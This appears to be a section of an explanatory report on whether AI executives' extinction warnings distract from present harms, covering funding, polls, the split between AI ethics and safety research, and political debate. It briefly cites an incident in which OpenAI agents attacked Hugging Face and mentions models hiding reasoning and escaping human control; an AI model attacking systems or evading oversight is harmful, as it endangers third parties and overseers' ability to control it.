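A trade-off seems most likely in funding. The figures below are rough and cover different periods, and much of the funded work fits more than one category.

| Purpose | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research, from philanthropy | Somewhat over $100 million | 2024 |
| AI's effects on rights, democracy and workers, pledged by ten American foundations | More than $200 million | Announced in November 2023, with no timetable |
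| Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations concerned with AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, work and security | $500 million | Five years from 2025 |
| Limiting climate change, from philanthropy | $9.3 billion to $15.8 billion | 2023 |

Humanity AI alone promises about $100 million a year, close to what donors gave to AI safety research in 2024. Money for work on AI's present effects has therefore grown since 2023, and some of that growth may have come because the warnings made foundations notice AI. The ten foundations announced their first pledge on the day the Bletchley summit opened, partly to propose different priorities.

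AI safety and AI ethics also have largely separate donors. More than half of the money for AI safety research in 2024 came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which support much of the work on AI ethics, had been funding civil rights and social justice for decades. A grant from Moskovitz to study loss of control of AI is more likely to take money from something else he might have funded, such as malaria nets, and seldom takes it from a group that Ford would have supported.

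Competition between concerns is easier to imagine in government, where they draw on a single budget. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute and £31 million into Responsible AI UK, a university network that studies how to make AI fair and accountable. The government announced the taskforce that April, before the extinction statement, and at first presented it as a way to build up Britain's own AI industry. A critic could call the difference in funding a distraction, but without the safety work, ministers might have spent the £100 million on computers instead.

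Nobody has settled this by following individual funders over time to see whether those that started giving to AI safety cut their other grants. The answer could also change soon. If Anthropic's founders gave AI safety 1% of the roughly $114 billion they have promised to donate, and did so in a single year, they would raise its funding to about ten times the 2024 total. Researchers who now study biased software might then move to AI safety for the funding, even if no foundation cut a grant.

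### Poverty, climate and other social concerns

There is least evidence about distraction from problems that don't come from AI. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important other social issues were, but they don't report the answers in their article. The content analyses start from articles about AI, so they can't show whether a newspaper dropped a story about malaria to make room for one about superintelligence.

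The little evidence available suggests that AI has not become the public's main worry. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents thought war, unemployment, climate change and mental health mattered more than AI, although AI had been in the news constantly for more than two years.

AI safety's budget is too small to have taken much money from the largest causes. If every philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety research in 2024 had gone to limiting climate change instead, climate philanthropy would have grown by about 1%. For the world's poorest people, the great loss of recent years was the closure of USAID, the American aid agency, in 2025. Musk led the cost-cutting effort that dismantled it, which is a good reason to worry about the power of an AI billionaire, but his warnings about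 AI had nothing to do with the closure.

Distraction from poverty is more plausible among a small group of people who once made poverty their priority. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, used to recommend work on a wide range of problems, including global health. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus on helping the arrival of AGI go well. Some graduates who would have worked on malaria will presumably now work on AI. The organization made this choice openly because it thinks the risk from AI is larger and more urgent, and whether the choice was a mistake depends on whether that view is right.

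A researcher could use September 2026 to measure the effect on the press. Newspaper editors didn't know in advance that Coxon would resign on the 8th, so they couldn't have planned their other coverage around him. The researcher could count stories about corruption, climate, health care and biased software in the weeks before and after his resignation, and compare them with the same weeks in earlier years. Bode's complaint would have evidence behind it if those stories fell as the AI stories rose, but not if the AI stories mostly replaced celebrity news and other stories about AI.

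## How the criticism has changed public debate

In American polls, most people distrust AI leaders, and most also worry that AI could threaten human survival. This suggests that critics have not convinced the public that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, since people who distrust the leaders and believed that ought to be fairly relaxed about AI.

### Distrusting the leaders and fearing AI

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. It also found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Because these figures add up to 147%, at least 47% of adults must both distrust AI leaders and share their worry about survival.

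In September, Politico polled over 2,000 adults about AI leaders' warnings of extinction. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that only 26% thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 63% saw at least a "moderate risk" that AI would end the human species, including 17% who thought it "almost certain".

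The figures don't establish Landymore's conclusion that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". He doesn't give the wording of the question, and someone who rejects the phrase "marketing stunt" may have no opinion about the leaders, or may still think they are trying to get favourable laws. People can also share an executive's fear without having got it from him. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) explained the fear of AI by mentioning *The Terminator*.

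Many people also seem to think AI companies have both good and bad motives. When CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May, 78% said the companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and 71% said they were doing it to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% said both. Most Democrats (83%) and Republicans (75%) chose the answer about power.

The table compares AI leaders with other things people distrust, using results from YouGov (2026) and a Pew survey described in the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

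| Object of trust | Little or no trust or confidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | 74% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| The government's ability to regulate AI | 67% | Pew, via University of Georgia |
| Companies' ability to develop AI responsibly | 59% | Pew, via University of Georgia |
| AI itself | 58% | YouGov |

A person can consistently distrust AI leaders and fear what they warn about. If a neighbour who often lies tells you that his dog bites, you will probably keep away from the dog, because he has little reason to make it up. If the warning is true, your distrust of him gives you more reason to worry, because you can't rely on him to shut the gate. Someone who thinks AI executives are greedy and careless likewise has an extra reason to fear what they build.

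#### Whether the criticism caused the distrust

The polls can't show how much of this distrust comes from critics of the leaders. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. But that share had risen for the previous two years, when critics were already calling the warnings hype and a distraction, so their criticism was evidently not enough to lower trust on its own.

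Fear for jobs may better explain the fall in trust. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. But Gallup asked about businesses in general, so its figures are only a rough guide to opinion of Altman or Amodei.

Public opinion can also change little despite a lot of news. In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March, even though the break-ins, Coxon's resignation, Amodei's call for a slowdown and the articles calling it all a sales pitch had come in between.

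### What happens when the messenger changes

An experiment could isolate the effect of the messenger. Researchers would give everyone the same warning about AI, but tell some people it came from Altman and others it came from a professor with no stake in AI. They would also tell half of each group how much money AI leaders stand to make. If the people who read about the money took the danger less seriously, the charge of self-interest would be the cause.

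*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, provides a rougher test. In a dial test, people listening to a speech turn a dial to show how they react to each part. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

The first script used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped treating future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

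In the CBS News poll, 86% of liberals thought AI companies wanted more power for themselves, compared with 75% of conservatives. Yet liberals were the group that found the executives' warnings convincing, so distrust of the executives probably wasn't what put the conservatives off. Perhaps the conservatives were resisting the regulation that the script went on to recommend, since many of them distrusted bureaucracy.

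The test has other weaknesses. Focus groups are small, and Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and admitting openly that the dangers sound like science fiction. Besides, a real attack is stronger evidence than an opinion, whoever describes it. So the result gives good reason to tell people about real incidents, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the executives' reputations matter.

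*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives some evidence of how people respond to warnings about AI from someone who doesn't run an AI company. It surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Soares, who also co-wrote the report on the survey, has an interest in selling the book but doesn't sell an AI product. However, people who choose to attend such an event may be unusually open to its message, and no similar audience heard the same talk from a chief executive for comparison.

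### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want to restrain AI companies, so the companies may benefit when the two groups quarrel. Many of the people who made the distraction charge in 2023 worked in AI ethics, and the charge often extended to the safety researchers who shared the executives' fears.

Some groups concerned with present harms still make this charge. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch in April 2026, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with the tobacco companies that escaped regulation by asking for more research. He thinks AI companies instead flood the debate with potential future risks. AlgorithmWatch's researchers had taken a milder position a year earlier.

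#### How far apart the researchers are

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, maps co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. It sorts the papers by keyword into ethics, safety or a mixture of the two, and reports that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field.

Roytburg and Miller also counted the co-authorship links separating one researcher from another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random among the same people, the figure rose to 21.5%, so the two groups are less connected than chance would predict, but not by an enormous margin.

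Roytburg and Miller call the links between AI ethics and AI safety fragile because a few people provide most of them. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the two fields. But that figure was 86.4% when they shuffled the labels, so nearly all of this dependence on a few people is a feature of the network as a whole and has little to do with a quarrel between the fields. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so many researchers evidently don't belong firmly to either camp.

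*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines how AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They then sorted the papers into four groups.

| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
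|---|---|
| Does not engage with it in substance | 3,373 |
| Sets its concerns alongside its own without combining them | 72 |
| Tries to connect the two fields' problems | 59 |
| Tries to discredit it | 32 |

Less than 1% of research papers are openly hostile. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to be hostile as safety papers, but only about 26 ethics papers were. Some of these argued that fears of losing control assume abilities AI often lacks, and others that talk of future threats hides present harm. Both arguments are part of the charge against AI leaders. Someone who knew the dispute only from newspapers and social media would probably expect far more hostility in the research.

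These counts depend on hard judgements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the model's scores with their own, and the two sets at first agreed only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which may have led them to adopt its mistakes. But even if the model had missed two thirds of the hostile papers, they would make up less than 3% of the total.

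Neither study shows that the distraction charge caused the split between AI ethics and AI safety research. The two main conferences on AI ethics have existed since 2018, and safety researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The two groups also use different methods. An ethics researcher might interview people whose loan applications a program rejected, while a safety researcher might test whether a model hides its reasoning. Safety researchers, in turn, complain that ethics papers call for justice or inclusion without explaining what engineers should build. With separate conferences, methods and donors, the two fields would probably have had little contact even without the distraction charge.

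#### Attempts at repair

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, holds conferences for both safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there, and pointed out that the association's call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want review panels with members from both fields, and tests that check for both kinds of failure at once. For example, a test might check whether a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards and whether it treats different groups of people fairly.

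Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are warier of merging the two communities, because disagreement between them can be useful. They would start with problems that both already study. The most promising is how to make a model follow human values, which safety researchers tend to treat as a technical problem and ethics researchers as a question of whose values count. But hostile papers are also common on this topic, since some critics deny that a model can combine the values of people who disagree.

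### Fear of AI joins anger at billionaires

Outside universities, distrust of billionaires and fear of AI have come to reinforce each other. A campaigner can accept that AI might escape human control and treat that as one more reason not to leave AI to a few very rich men.

Senator Bernie Sanders has combined criticism of AI billionaires with warnings about AI's dangers more prominently than anyone else in American politics. In a Guardian essay in December 2025, he objected that a handful of the world's richest people, including Musk and Zuckerberg, were deciding how AI would change society. He also worried there about lost jobs, loneliness, and superintelligent machines taking control of the planet. That month he called for a halt to building new data centers. He had discussed AI in public with Hinton a few weeks earlier, so he had a source for his warnings who didn't run an AI company.

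Sanders's position does not fit easily into the distraction argument. He shares most of Lennard's complaints about the executives, but he uses the risk of losing control of AI to strengthen his case about jobs and power. His campaign also shows how easily a critic can repeat the industry's claims. In October 2025 his Senate staff published a report that attacked technology oligarchs and warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The staff had produced that estimate with ChatGPT, one of the products whose effects the report was predicting.

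By September 2026 this combination was common in left-wing news. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put fear of extinction and the "corruption" of the industry in one headline. The article quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and thorough testing. Common Dreams also reported a poll in which more than two thirds of voters agreed with an AI proposal from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

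The alliance extends to the right. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, made in March with progressives, trade unions and religious groups. Its 34 principles include keeping humans in charge, preventing the concentration of power and holding companies accountable. Bannon and the trade unions would disagree about much else, and principles are easier to agree on than a law, but the declaration let them oppose corporate power and express fears of losing control of AI together.

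#### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

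Bender had dismissed the same organisation's 2023 warning about extinction as a media stunt, but this statement could hardly have advertised Anthropic. Like the campaigners' attack on Anthropic's draft bill in October, it is evidence against the idea that the campaigners work for the companies.

However, the signers agreed on little. A safety researcher could sign because he thought Anthropic was taking terrible risks, and an accelerationist because he thought its talk of safety was hypocritical. The long list of signatures is good evidence that Anthropic has annoyed many people, but weaker evidence about what it should do, because some signers wanted it to halt its work and others only wanted it to complain less.

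The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. Critics concerned with present harms had attacked the same decision. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was giving up a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought its policies had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on ordinary chatbot errors. She and the safety researchers want Anthropic to focus on different risks, but they agree that nobody should rely on the company's own claims about its safety.

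### The charge as an argument against regulation

Officials who want few rules for AI can use the same charge for the opposite purpose. Sacks has done so most often, by calling Amodei's proposals a bid for regulatory capture. The charge is especially useful to such officials because a politician who opposes safety rules may look like a friend of big companies. If a big company proposed the rules, he can present himself as its opponent.

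Distrust of Amodei is a good reason not to let him write the law, but it doesn't justify going without one. If he can't be trusted to describe the danger honestly, he probably can't be trusted to manage it unsupervised. An official who really believed the charge could hire his own experts, ignore Anthropic's draft and write rules Anthropic would dislike.

The charge has probably not changed many officials' minds. The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation since January 2025, long before Amodei called for a slowdown. Trump's main objection to slowing down is that China would gain an advantage, an objection that does not depend on what Amodei wants. The charge may have made the administration's position easier to defend, but the administration would probably have held that position anyway.

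The public still supports rules for AI despite the charge. In the October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, reported by Fortune, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, concern about losing control of AI did not seem to reduce concern about present harms.

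Conservatives in Engagious' groups were wary of "more regulation" in general but reluctantly accepted particular measures. Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So even if an official convinces voters that Amodei is exaggerating, they may still want him regulated.

Some business advisers expected chief executives' talk of doom to backfire. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) noted in March that such talk might be honest, but could encourage voters to demand regulation. An executive who wanted to avoid regulation would have done better not to talk this way.

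### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, a debate about how much power AI should have turned into an argument about what Anthropic's leaders secretly wanted. On 25 November, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited Amodei's earlier remarks about letting AI make life-or-death decisions. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

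Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

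Amodei's distinction is useful, but it leaves out the hardest cases. A self-driving car makes life-and-death decisions, yet most people who accept such cars don't think they have given up self-government. A program that allocated the last intensive care beds or set interest rates would also be completing a task, and might do it better than a person. Whether Amodei favours surrendering free will has little bearing on what the public has to decide: which of these jobs to hand over, who could overrule the machine, and how anyone could take a job back once people had forgotten how to do it.

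Altman and Wang also had motives, since both compete with Amodei's company, Anthropic. They risked nothing by agreeing, because about eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Anyone who discounts Amodei's denial because of his shares also has reason to discount their statements.

Yet motives were more relevant here than they are to whether AI is dangerous. Anthropic's staff decide how Claude behaves, and outsiders can't easily check what they are aiming for. If many of them think people ought to hand over power, that could affect Claude's behavior, just as a pilot's views on obeying air traffic control could affect a flight. The report also helped by getting Amodei to say publicly that AI should answer to democratic processes, a position critics can now hold him to.

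### Scrutiny gained and warnings ignored

The criticism could do the most good by making people ask for evidence that doesn't come from the companies. Many Americans do ask for it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. At least 60% of adults must therefore both distrust the leaders and want such standards. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll by a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, found that voters preferred required reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones by nearly three to one.

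The criticism doesn't explain all of the public support for AI tests, because people who trust AI leaders but fear the technology also have reason to want them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) illustrates how hard it is to separate distrust of companies from fear of AI. The apparent effect of trust in companies on support for regulation depended on whether the statistical model also accounted for how risky people thought AI was. Trust in government had a clearer relationship with support, and people who trusted the government more were more likely to want both mild and strict rules.

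Despite this benefit, the criticism may also lead people to ignore a true warning because a billionaire gave it. Politico's poll gives a rough upper limit on how many Americans have done so. Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk of extinction or none, so at most 22% could have dismissed both the leaders and the danger, even if all of them also called the warnings a marketing stunt. The true figure is probably lower, and some of those people would have been unworried even if nobody had mentioned the leaders' money.

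A small share of the public can still matter if it includes decision-makers. One senator who thinks every warning is a sales pitch could block a bill that most voters want. Dismissing warnings would also do the most harm when only insiders can see the danger. The big AI companies work with models they haven't yet released, as Axios pointed out in September. If one of those models did something alarming in a laboratory, the first people to know would be the executives and employees whom the public trusts least. An engineer with no fortune might struggle to be heard because people had lost patience with his employer.

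Independent testing would help, because a tester could confirm the engineer's account and listeners would not have to trust his employer. But people can distrust the testers too. In the CBS News poll, 67% thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and a woman in one of Engagious' liberal groups asked who was "regulating the regulators". A tester paid by Anthropic would face the same doubts as Anthropic, and a government tester would need to be free to publish results that embarrassed the government.
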